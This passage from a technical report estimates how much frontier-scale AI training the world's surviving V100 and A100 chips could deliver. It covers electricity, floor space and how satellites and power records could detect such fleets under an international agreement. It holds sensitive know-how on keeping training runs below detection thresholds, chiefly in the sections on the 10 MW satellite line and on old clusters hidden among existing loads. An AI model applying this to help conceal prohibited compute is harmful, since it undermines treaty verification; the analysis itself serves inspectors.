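| Saudi Aramco | 7,912 V100s | 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Russia, known owners only | 4,500 A100s, 1,200 V100s | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
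| Leonardo supercomputer (Italy) | 13,824 A100s | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Meta's Research SuperCluster | 16,000 A100s | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Average of four large US technology companies | 170,000 A100s | 1.8 × 10^26 | 37% | 18% |
| China | 275,000 A100s and A800s | 3.0 × 10^26 | 59% | 30% |
| All chips whose owner cannot be inferred | 430,000 A100s | 4.6 × 10^26 | 93% | 46% |
| World total, middle estimate | 1.45 million A100s and A800s, 370,000 V100s | 1.7 × 10^27 | 340% | 170% |

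A single supercomputer can deliver only a few percent of a frontier run. Delivering a tenth of a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days takes about 93,000 A100s, nearly seven times as many as Leonardo has. Only the largest cloud companies, or a government that could combine the fleets of many owners, would have that many.

China's result depends heavily on whether the count includes Huawei's Ascend 910B. At 40% utilization, the estimated 600,000 910Bs would add 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP and bring China's total to about 10^27, equal to a whole frontier run. But 40% is untested for a fleet of that kind. Huawei reached only about 4% when it trained PanGu-Σ on the first Ascend 910, partly because of the memory-saving method it used.

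The world's surviving V100s and A100s supply only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, but they could complete more than one frontier run because a developer's largest run uses a small part of the computing power the developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of that served customers, and much of the rest probably went to experiments. A run of 10^27 FLOP over 100 days needs about 290,000 H100s at 40% utilization, or 17% of OpenAI's total.

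Individual data centers also now rival the old fleet. Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 such runs each month in December 2025, using 16-bit arithmetic. The world's surviving V100s and A100s could complete about 24 a month. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Tennessee data center of that name at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the middle estimate for the old fleet.

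### Why the world total is an upper bound

No state could use all these chips for one run, because they belong to owners in dozens of countries. The United States would come closest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If A100s were distributed the same way, about a million of the surviving ones would be in the United States. The true number is probably lower, since China seems to have bought closer to a fifth of the A100s.

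Even within one country, a government would have to take chips away from paying customers and combine machines that differ in memory, interconnect and software. It would then need time and a suitable building to move them to one site, or it would have to leave them where they are and train over much slower links between sites.

There is also no record of anyone training a model on more than about 25,000 A100s, so assuming 40% utilization on a million chips means extrapolating to 40 times that scale. This assumption calls for caution because utilization dropped sharply at the largest scale in experiments on the Frontier supercomputer. At the per-chip failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a job on 1.45 million chips would be interrupted every two minutes, so the owner would need software that recovers almost instantly.

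All the world's old chips together could deliver at most 170% of a frontier run, so whether inspectors can ignore them depends on how they are distributed. If the upper bound were 1%, inspectors could ignore the chips without knowing where any of them were. The 430,000 A100s without a traceable owner matter most here, and they too are probably scattered among many owners.

### Which assumptions matter most

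Running 100,000 A100s at 40% utilization for 100 days would deliver 11% of the compute for a 10^27 FLOP run. The next table starts from this case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Share of the frontier run | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 21% to 48% | 5.7% to 13% | 2.3 |
| Run length | 35 to 270 days | 3.8% to 29% | 7.7 |
| Surviving chips | 57,000 to 159,000 | 6.1% to 17% | 2.8 |
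| FP8 or FP4 in the modern run | doubles its size, or no effect | 5.4% to 11% | 2.0 |
| Size of the modern run | 2.5 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.3% to 36% | 8.3 |

Of the assumptions about the old fleet, the length of the training run matters most. The low value is the time Llama 2 70B took to train. The high value comes from Epoch AI, which argues that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense. A developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake one that started earlier.

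That argument is weaker for a state that an agreement has cut off from new chips, because it gains less by waiting. Over two years, the same 100,000 A100s could deliver 79% of a 10^27 FLOP run. The limit would then be how long the operators could keep the machines running and avoid discovery.

Utilization has a narrower range. The high value is Falcon 180B's. The low value comes from *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a recent model trained at 65.5 TFLOP/s per chip in the main phase, 21% of a rated speed that matches the A100's. Utilization fell to 14% during training on long texts and stayed well below 10% in the final fine-tuning stages. Those stages took up little of this model's training, but a model that needed more of them would have a lower average. Software improvements are unlikely to raise utilization quickly, since Epoch AI found that it rose by only about 10% a year among 22 large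 models.

The range for surviving chips gives a fleet of 100,000 the same proportional uncertainty as the world count of A100s and A800s (0.82 to 2.3 million). A single country's count may be less certain than the world count.

The effect of number formats depends on how analysts estimated the size of the modern run. Epoch prefers to count operations from the number of parameters and tokens, and it counts an FP8 operation the same as a 16-bit one. A run of 10^27 operations counted this way would need the same number of operations on A100s, which would do them in 16 bits. FP8 then lets the newer chips finish faster without changing the share of the run that the old fleet could deliver.

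If analysts instead worked from the number of chips and assumed 16-bit speeds, they would underestimate the size of a run done in FP8 or FP4. In practice, these formats make training about 1.5 to 2 times faster, so the run could be up to twice as large as estimated and the old fleet's share as little as half the estimate.

The size of the modern run has the widest range of any input, and better records of old chips would not narrow it. Setting every assumption about the old fleet and the number format to its worst value gives a share of 0.6%, and setting them all to their best gives 55%. Both extremes are unlikely, but a claim that 100,000 A100s could deliver "about a tenth" of a frontier run could still be off by a factor of several.

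### Measuring the fleet against a fixed level of ability

The largest run is a poor guide to what a small fleet could produce, because highly capable models can be trained with far less compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. At Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 61,000 A100s could have completed the GPT-5 run in 100 days.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers some models that advanced the frontier, but that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest, could have used more. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 93,000 A100s, about a third of the A100s and A800s in China, running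 for 100 days.

The table gives the number of old chips needed to match the training compute of several models in 100 days, at the same utilization as before.

| Model | Training FLOP | A100s needed | V100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,100 | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 3,700 | 12,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 4,600 | 15,000 |
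| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | 7 × 10^24 | 6,500 | 22,000 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 61,000 | 200,000 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic), upper limit | 10^26 | 93,000 | 310,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10^27 | 930,000 | 3.1 million |

*ÜberWeb* (2026) gives the figure for Trinity Large, a sparse model with 400 billion parameters, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the one for DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, which has 35 billion active parameters, on about 34 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

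By this measure, many old fleets are large enough to matter. Leonardo alone could repeat the gpt-oss-120B run three times in 100 days. Perlmutter, with 7,168 A100s, could match the 7 × 10^24 FLOP used to train MAI-Base-1. Microsoft then used reinforcement learning, which that figure excludes, to turn the base into a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, and performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests.

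These comparisons cover only the final run and assume that the owner of the old chips already knows how to train such a model. Old chips may also be less efficient on a sparse model than on the dense models that the 40% figure comes from.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

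compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 for *g*, the factor by which the compute needed to train a given model falls each year. At the low end, a model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 1.7 × 10^24 next year. At the high end, it would take 8 × 10^22, which 77 A100s could do in 100 days. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of frontier AI.

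GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120B provide a rough check. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B about two and a half years after GPT-4, and it is more capable despite taking about a quarter of the compute. That implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of at least 1.8 a year. The true factor must be higher, because this calculation doesn't include the later model's gain in capability.

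The estimates differ so widely partly because better algorithms are hard to separate from better data. One forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that Google's Gopher used roughly a tenth of the compute to match the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia model families on a test of everyday reasoning. Gopher's developers described no algorithm that would obviously explain the difference, so better data is a likely cause. Gopher was also the oldest of the three, so the methods and data available to one developer may not be available to others even years later.

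The comment also acknowledges that some of the larger gains in recent models come from distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. The owner of an old fleet would need access to a stronger model to benefit from this. A rate near 60 may therefore overstate what an isolated group could achieve. A group that could use published methods and the best open models would do better.

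### Why the two measures move apart

The old fleet's share of the largest run falls as developers build larger clusters, but the fleet can train increasingly capable models because each FLOP achieves more. The table follows 100,000 A100s from 2025 to 2028. It assumes that the largest run grows fivefold a year after 2026 and ignores chip losses. The last two columns give the number of A100s needed to match gpt-oss-120B's ability in 100 days.

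| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Share that 100,000 A100s could deliver | A100s needed, 3-fold progress a year | A100s needed, 60-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 22% | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 2026 | 10^27 | 11% | 1,500 | 77 |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.2% | 520 | 1 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 0.4% | 170 | less than 1 |

Progress of 60-fold a year probably could not last that long, because by 2028 it would let a single A100 train a model as capable as gpt-oss-120B in two days. But even at the low rate, the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 27 in three years.

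The owner of an old fleet would not catch up with the leading developers, who benefit from the same progress and have more chips each year. But Barnett is concerned with absolute capabilities, since a dangerous model is still dangerous when someone else has a better one. Barnett therefore warns that a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine an agreement even if they are a small share of the world's total.

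The same formula gives the time an old fleet would need to reach today's frontier. A fleet of 100,000 A100s falls short of a 10^27 run by a factor of 9.3. It could match that run's model in about two years if progress is threefold a year, or in six or seven months if progress is 60-fold a year. For 10,000 A100s, the delays are about four years and 13 months. Having a tenth as many chips therefore adds about two years at the low rate and less than seven months at the high one.

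Under an agreement, a ban on large runs would stop the frontier from growing, so the old fleet's share would shrink only as chips were lost. Algorithmic progress would slow only if the agreement also restricted research, as the draft by Barnett and colleagues proposes. Breakage and scrapping remove about 3% of A100s a year in the middle case, so one year of threefold algorithmic progress would make up for about 36 years of losses.

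## Engineering estimates of electricity, floor space and visibility

An old fleet needs more chips than a new one to reach the same computing rate, so it also needs more electricity, racks and cooling equipment. A large site's electricity use and cooling equipment are easier to notice from outside than its chips. Comparing an old fleet with a new one that has the same computing rate shows how much larger the old one would be.

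The 16-bit rate of 100,000 H100s is 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Matching it takes about 317,000 A100s, 791,000 V100s or 44,000 B200s. At 40% utilization, which is optimistic for the V100s, any of these fleets would complete 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about a third of a 2026 frontier run.

### Electricity

At their maximum ratings, the chips alone would draw 70 MW for the H100s, 127 MW for the A100s, 237 MW for the V100s and 44 MW for the B200s. Servers need much more power to run their processors, memory, fans and network cards as well. According to Nvidia's specifications, its DGX A100 server, which holds eight A100s, draws up to 6.5 kW, twice what the chips use. The DGX H100, also with eight chips, draws up to 10.2 kW.

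Nvidia made two V100 servers with quite different power overheads. The DGX-1 datasheet (2018) lists 3.5 kW for eight chips, and the DGX-2 datasheet (2018) lists 10 kW for sixteen, which is 43% more per chip. The usual figure for the DGX B200, an eight-chip Blackwell server, is 14.3 kW.

The table adds an assumed 30% to the server power for cooling and for losses in power distribution. An efficient modern site would need less. The last column is the electricity bill for a 100-day run at an assumed 8 cents per kWh.

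| System | Chips | Chip power (MW) | Server power (MW) | With cooling (MW) | Bill for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 | 44,000 | 44 | 79 | 102 | $20 million |
| DGX H100 | 100,000 | 70 | 128 | 166 | $32 million |
| DGX A100 | 317,000 | 127 | 258 | 335 | $64 million |
| DGX-1 (V100) | 791,000 | 237 | 346 | 450 | $86 million |
| DGX-2 (V100) | 791,000 | 237 | 495 | 643 | $123 million |

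The 317,000 A100s would fill about 39,600 servers, which would draw 258 MW at 6.5 kW each. Cooling would raise this to 335 MW. Over 2,400 hours the site would use about 804,000 MWh, which would cost $64 million at $80 per MWh.

These figures are probably too high, because a server rarely draws its maximum power for weeks at a time. The chips themselves may come close to their maximum. Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives the typical power of an eight-chip H100 board as 5,600 W, which is eight times the chip's 700 W maximum. Most of the overestimate is therefore likely to be in the rest of the server and in the cooling. The energy accounting for Meta's LLaMA models gives a lower figure of about 440 W per A100, which is the chip's maximum plus 10%. At that rate the A100 fleet would draw 140 MW, but this leaves out most of the server.

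Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that a large Google site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. That is 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, close to the table's 1.3 kW for a DGX H100. A100 servers need 2.6 kW to match the computing rate of one H100, and V100 servers need 3.5–4.9 kW.

These ratios are for 16-bit arithmetic. If the newer chips train in FP8, the old fleet's relative electricity use per unit of training is 1.5 to 2 times higher still.

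Even so, the electricity bill would not deter a determined owner who already has A100s and cannot buy new chips. Using A100s instead of H100s adds about $32 million to the electricity bill for a 100-day run. That is about 1% of the cost of replacing the fleet with 100,000 H100s, which would be $2.65 billion at $26,500 each, the average price of Nvidia's flagship chips in 2023. Even at 24 cents per kWh, electricity for the A100 run would cost under $200 million.

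Supplying the power is harder than paying for it. A site for the A100 fleet would need a 335 MW connection. That is more power than the computing equipment at Google's Omaha site uses, and the fleet would do only half as much computation.

### Racks and floor space

The number of racks depends on how much power and cooling each one can get. The following estimates assume 10 kW per rack in an ordinary older data center and 40 kW in a modern air-cooled one. They allow 3 m² of floor per rack, including its share of the aisles but not the rooms for cooling and electrical equipment.

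| System | Racks at 10 kW | Floor area (m²) | Racks at 40 kW | Floor area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 | too much power for one rack | – | 2,700 | 8,200 |
| DGX H100 | too much power for one rack | – | 4,200 | 12,500 |
| DGX A100 | 39,600 | 119,000 | 6,600 | 19,800 |
| DGX-1 (V100) | 49,500 | 148,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| DGX-2 (V100) | 49,500 | 148,000 | 12,400 | 37,100 |

An older rack has room for one DGX A100 or two DGX-1s, but a single DGX H100 slightly exceeds its power limit. In a modern rack, six DGX A100s use 39 kW and take up 36 of the usual 42 units of height. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks are far denser. About 550 of them would match the computing power of 100,000 H100s and occupy roughly 1,700 m². Each rack is usually estimated to use about 120 kW, which gives a total of 66 MW.

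The A100 fleet therefore takes up to 70 times the floor area of the densest Blackwell system. For scale, ENERGY STAR, the US government's energy-efficiency program, lists a certified Kentucky data center built in 2008 with 78,699 square feet (7,300 m²) of floor space. At 10 kW per rack, the A100s would fill about 16 buildings of that size.

Old chips need more space, but more kinds of buildings can house them. For example, a room limited to 5 kW per rack could power only the DGX-1.

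### What satellites and power records can detect

The argument for looking at electricity use is older than most current verification proposals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested that governments could find undeclared data centers through their energy use, which rises directly with computation. It also called infrared imaging particularly promising, because chips give off so much heat.

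The computing power that a given amount of electricity can support depends on the chip. Servers drawing 100 MW could provide the computing power of 127,000 H100s if they used B200s, 39,000 if they used A100s, or as few as 20,000 if they used V100s. Inspectors who measured only the load could not tell which of these chips the servers used.

In their July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

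Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite images. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 m² but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are only economical above 5–10 MW. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. At 1 MW, data centers typically use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the equipment looks like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

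Power records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Data centers can stand out in these records because they draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. At 10 MW, inspectors would have a manageable list of candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses also have loads of that size.

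The methods also require different kinds of access. Satellites can observe a country without its permission. Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace, and power monitoring needs the cooperation of its utilities.

#### How firm the 10 MW line is

The line is based largely on a single satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

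The four missed sites were the only ones below 10 MW in the sample. None was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results are consistent with a detection limit anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that satellites always miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The reported results do not include how many ordinary buildings the classifier mistook for data centers. This matters for a nationwide search, because wrongly flagging one building in a thousand would give inspectors 1,000 false alarms per million buildings searched.

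Real searches suggest that 10 MW may be optimistic for public methods. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps large sites from satellite images, building permits and local records. Epoch's method can miss obscure sites and those under 100 MW, and its power estimates from cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two. However, Epoch aims to document the largest AI data centers, and a treaty inspectorate would look harder for small ones.

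Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. They write that if the owner is hiding it, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other checks, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers.

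### Why old chips reach the line sooner

Detection depends on a site's power and heat. Older chips use more power for the same computing, so a site that uses them becomes visible at a lower computing rate. At 6.5 kW per server, 10 MW would supply about 1,540 DGX A100 servers, which contain about 12,300 A100s. Each A100 has about 0.32 times the computing rate of an H100, so together they equal about 3,900 H100s.

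The next table repeats the calculation for the other servers. Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 10,000 H100s is based on 1 kW per chip, about a fifth less than the DGX H100's maximum. The fourth column applies the same proportional reduction to all the servers. The last column uses the chip counts at maximum power, with 40% utilization (30% for V100s).

| System | Chips at 10 MW | H100-equivalents, maximum power | H100-equivalents, 22% below maximum | FLOP in 100 days |
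|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 | 5,600 | 12,700 | 16,200 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| DGX H100 | 7,800 | 7,800 | 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| DGX A100 | 12,300 | 3,900 | 5,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| DGX-1 (V100) | 22,900 | 2,900 | 3,700 | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| DGX-2 (V100) | 16,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 5.2 × 10^24 |

An A100 site therefore reaches the 10 MW threshold at half the computing rate of an H100 site, and a V100 site reaches it at about a quarter to slightly more than a third of the H100 rate. Counting cooling toward the 10 MW would lower all the figures at maximum power by 23%.

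Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and judge this too little to be a useful sign of a secret data center. Matching that computing rate with older chips would take about 13 MW on A100s or 17–25 MW on V100s, enough in either case to be a useful sign by their standard.

The efficiency gap between old and new chips is growing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028, or about 23,000 per 10 MW. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* projects future hardware at 27 million H100-equivalents on 7.4 GW, or about 36,000 per 10 MW. A 10 MW site using A100s would still hold only about 3,900. If an agreement stopped the supply of new chips, cheaters would therefore be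 left with hardware that is easier to notice because it needs more power for the same amount of computing.

This advantage helps inspectors only if the runs they need to find are large. A 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days would take 930,000 A100s, which would draw about 750 MW of server power. But a run at 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would take only about 930 A100s. These would draw 0.75 MW, within the range of the sites that Clymer's classifier missed, and use about $190,000 of electricity. V100s would draw 1.4–1.9 MW for the same run, still well below the 10 MW line. An A100 site drawing less than 10 MW could complete a run 13 times the ban threshold in the same time.

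### Loads that are neither new nor unusual

A site that draws more than 10 MW is visible as a large user of power, but that doesn't identify it as an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Most data centers also do work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than 20% of data-center power, though its share has probably grown since.

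Old chips are especially hard to pick out from this background because most were installed years ago. New construction and sudden increases in load are useful signs of a new AI site, but a cluster of A100s that has run since 2021 shows neither. Switching it from customer jobs to a prohibited training run need not change the building. Some of the newest chips also require liquid cooling, which may be recognizable from outside, whereas DGX A100s are air-cooled.

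Few of the known old clusters would reach 10 MW on their own. Leonardo's 13,824 A100s would draw between 6 MW (counting little more than the chips) and 11 MW (at the maximum draw of DGX servers). Meta's 16,000 would draw 7–13 MW. Almost all the other single machines with a known owner are smaller. Many share a building with newer equipment, so an outside observer would see only the site's total load.

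Floor space is not much of an obstacle either. A 10 MW group of A100 servers would take up about 4,600 m² in an older data center, less than the Kentucky building has. ENERGY STAR doesn't publish that building's power capacity, so this comparison covers only floor space.

Together, the world's surviving V100s and A100s would draw about 1.3–1.4 GW at maximum server power. They would be impossible to miss in one place, but they are spread over many existing sites, so finding them would depend more on declarations and customer records than on images.

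A search can also find most AI chips and still miss many of the old ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026) reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in giant data centers and the rest through sales records. If the missing 1.5% refers to computing power, it equals about 300,000 H100s out of a world stock of 20 million. That is 60% of the computing power in the middle estimate for surviving V100s and A100s, which have some of the poorest sales records.

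## Measurements of old chips in inference, reinforcement learning and data processing

Besides pretraining, the initial training of a model on large datasets, developers use chips to run finished models for customers, generate rollouts (the output that a model learns from in reinforcement learning), and write and filter training data. The performance gap between old and new chips is smaller for most of these other tasks than for pretraining.

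### Why generating text suits old chips

One failed chip can stop a whole pretraining run. But a company serving a model loads separate copies onto small groups of chips, and each copy answers its own prompts, so a failure stops only one copy and the groups don't need a fast network between them. Reinforcement learning rollouts can also run on separate groups of chips in this way.

Memory bandwidth is the other advantage. Inference, or running a model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, so each parameter fetched from memory is used for many tokens, and arithmetic speed limits how fast the chip runs. In decode, the chip writes one token at a time and must fetch the parameters again for each. The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB in a 16-bit format. An 80 GB A100 needs 7.8 milliseconds to fetch them but only 0.05 milliseconds to do the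 arithmetic for one token.

The table compares each chip with the H100, which has a value of 1 in every column. For the A100 (812.5 W) and H100 (1,275 W), the last column uses the server power per chip from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). For the other two chips, it uses the maximum power draw of Nvidia's DGX-1 and DGX B200 servers.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per watt |
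|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| A100 40 GB | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| A100 80 GB | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The surviving V100s, A100s and A800s in the middle estimate have as much total memory bandwidth as 770,000 to 980,000 H100s, depending on how many of the A100s have 80 GB of memory. Their total 16-bit computing speed matches that of only 500,000 H100s.

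This advantage shrinks when a chip generates many texts at once, because one fetch of the parameters then serves all of them. With 16-bit parameters and short texts, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 150 simultaneous texts on an 80 GB A100 and about 300 on an H100. Beyond about 300 texts, the A100's relative value falls toward 0.32. Long texts raise it again, because the chip must also fetch stored data about every earlier token.

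### Serving models on mixed generations

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington compared the A100 with the H100 in *Splitwise* (2023). They ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on eight-chip servers, using requests modeled on two of Microsoft's commercial services. The table gives results for the median request, with each server handling one request at a time.

| Measurement | Coding, A100 | Coding, H100 | Conversation, A100 | Conversation, H100 |
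|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token (ms) | 185 | 95 | 155 | 84 |
| Time per later token (ms) | 52 | 31 | 40 | 28 |
| Energy per request (Wh) | 1.37 | 1.37 | 7.9 | 9.4 |

The A100s generated text at 60–70% of the H100s' speed, close to the bandwidth ratio of 0.61. They used no more energy per request and cost 19–33% less at the rental prices of the time.

Bandwidth cannot be the whole explanation, however. Eight A100s have enough bandwidth to read the model's 140 GB of parameters in 8.6 milliseconds, but they achieved only about a fifth of the speed this allows. Software overhead and communication between the chips probably took up most of the remaining time.

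*Splitwise* proposes using one group of chips to process each prompt and another to generate the answer. One version uses H100s for prompts and A100s for answers. In simulated clusters, the best designs handled up to 1.4 times as many requests at 20% lower cost.

*HAWK* (2026) describes splitting as now widely adopted in commercial serving systems, though usually for reasons other than reusing old chips. *Toward Sustainable Distributed LLM Inference* (2026) cites later work that found splitting better for some response-time targets and worse for others.

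For mixed hardware, *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) recommends processing prompts on chips with strong arithmetic and weak memory, and generating text on chips with strong memory and weak arithmetic. The A100 can do either job, depending on the chips it is paired with. In *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), one 80 GB A100 generates text while four newer Tenstorrent chips, which have cheaper and slower memory, process the prompts. The tests cover models of up to 32 billion parameters and use a 2026 version of vLLM, a popular serving program, so current software still supports the A100 in this role.

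The arrangement works less well when the older chip also has less memory. *Cronus* (2025) explains that a weaker chip generating text can run out of room for the stored data about earlier tokens. It then handles fewer requests, and the stronger chip sits idle. This is a problem for V100s and 40 GB A100s, whereas an 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100.

### Generating rollouts

In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts depends mainly on bandwidth, while updating the model depends mainly on arithmetic. Many developers now run the two steps at the same time on separate groups of chips.

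In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of chips like the V100 and A100. They generated rollouts on two Chinese chips with similar specifications, alone and together with Nvidia's H800, and always updated the model on H800s. The last two rows of the table give each chip's hourly price divided by its bandwidth and by its arithmetic rate.

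| | BI-V150 | A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable Nvidia chip | V100 | A100 80 GB | H100 |
| 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 64 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 800 | 1,935 | 3,350 |
| Price per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Hourly price per 1,000 GB/s | $0.28 | $0.35 | $0.60 |
| Hourly price per 1,000 TFLOP/s | $2.29 | $2.14 | $2.02 |

Arithmetic costs about the same on the H800, BI-V150 and A910X, but bandwidth costs roughly half as much on the BI-V150 and A910X, the two weaker chips. Consistent with this, a pool of 16 BI-V150s and 16 A910Xs produced the most tokens per dollar in measurements with an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding H800s made the pool faster but less cost-efficient.

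The H800s were most useful for long texts. A chip still generating a long text cannot switch to the updated model, and the text becomes less useful for training as the model changes. Li and colleagues therefore moved long texts to the H800s and kept the cheaper chips busy with short ones. Across the mixed pools, their scheduling method raised output by up to 48% over the best existing method.

Bandwidth was only a rough guide to speed. On short texts, the BI-V150 was faster than the A910X, although it has 41% as much bandwidth. Differences in design and software can evidently matter more than the specifications, so these results may not apply exactly to Nvidia's old chips.

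*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain with the H20, which Nvidia made for China with weak arithmetic but high memory bandwidth. Generating rollouts cost 2.7 times less per token on the H20 than on the H800, while training cost 3.1 times less on the H800. For the same budget, 24 H20s and 24 H800s together completed the work at least 1.49 times as fast as either chip alone. The A100 should benefit less from this division of labor, because it has less memory bandwidth than the H800, while the H20 has more.

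In *HetRL*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 24 A100s, the strongest chips in their tests. They then added 24 L40S and 16 L4 chips, which are newer but have much less bandwidth. This raised the total rated arithmetic speed by a factor of 2.4 and the total listed bandwidth by a factor of 1.5, and training ran 1.57 to 2.0 times as fast. In a separate test on a smaller model, mixing chip types made little difference to final accuracy.

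These experiments also used slow connections between sites. Li and colleagues linked their clusters at 20 gigabits per second, and HetRL's simulated links between continents were as slow as 0.9 gigabits per second. After each update, the new parameters must reach the chips that generate rollouts. These speeds are manageable for small models, but sending a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 7 minutes at 20 gigabits per second and two and a half hours at 0.9.

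### Filtering and writing training data

Data filtering suits old chips because it uses small models and can be split into any number of independent jobs. For its FineWeb-Edu dataset (2024), Hugging Face had a large model score about 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those scores. Running the classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours. This work is mostly arithmetic, so the chips should be compared by 16-bit speed. By that measure, 1,000 A100s would need 19 hours and 1,000 V100s about two days.

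Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training other models. One dataset that Li and colleagues used, SYNTHETIC-1, contains two million reasoning traces that contributors generated collaboratively with DeepSeek-R1. Generating these traces is decode work, so memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic. The work is even easier to distribute than rollouts, because contributors don't need to exchange anything while the model is writing.

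### Running a trillion-parameter model

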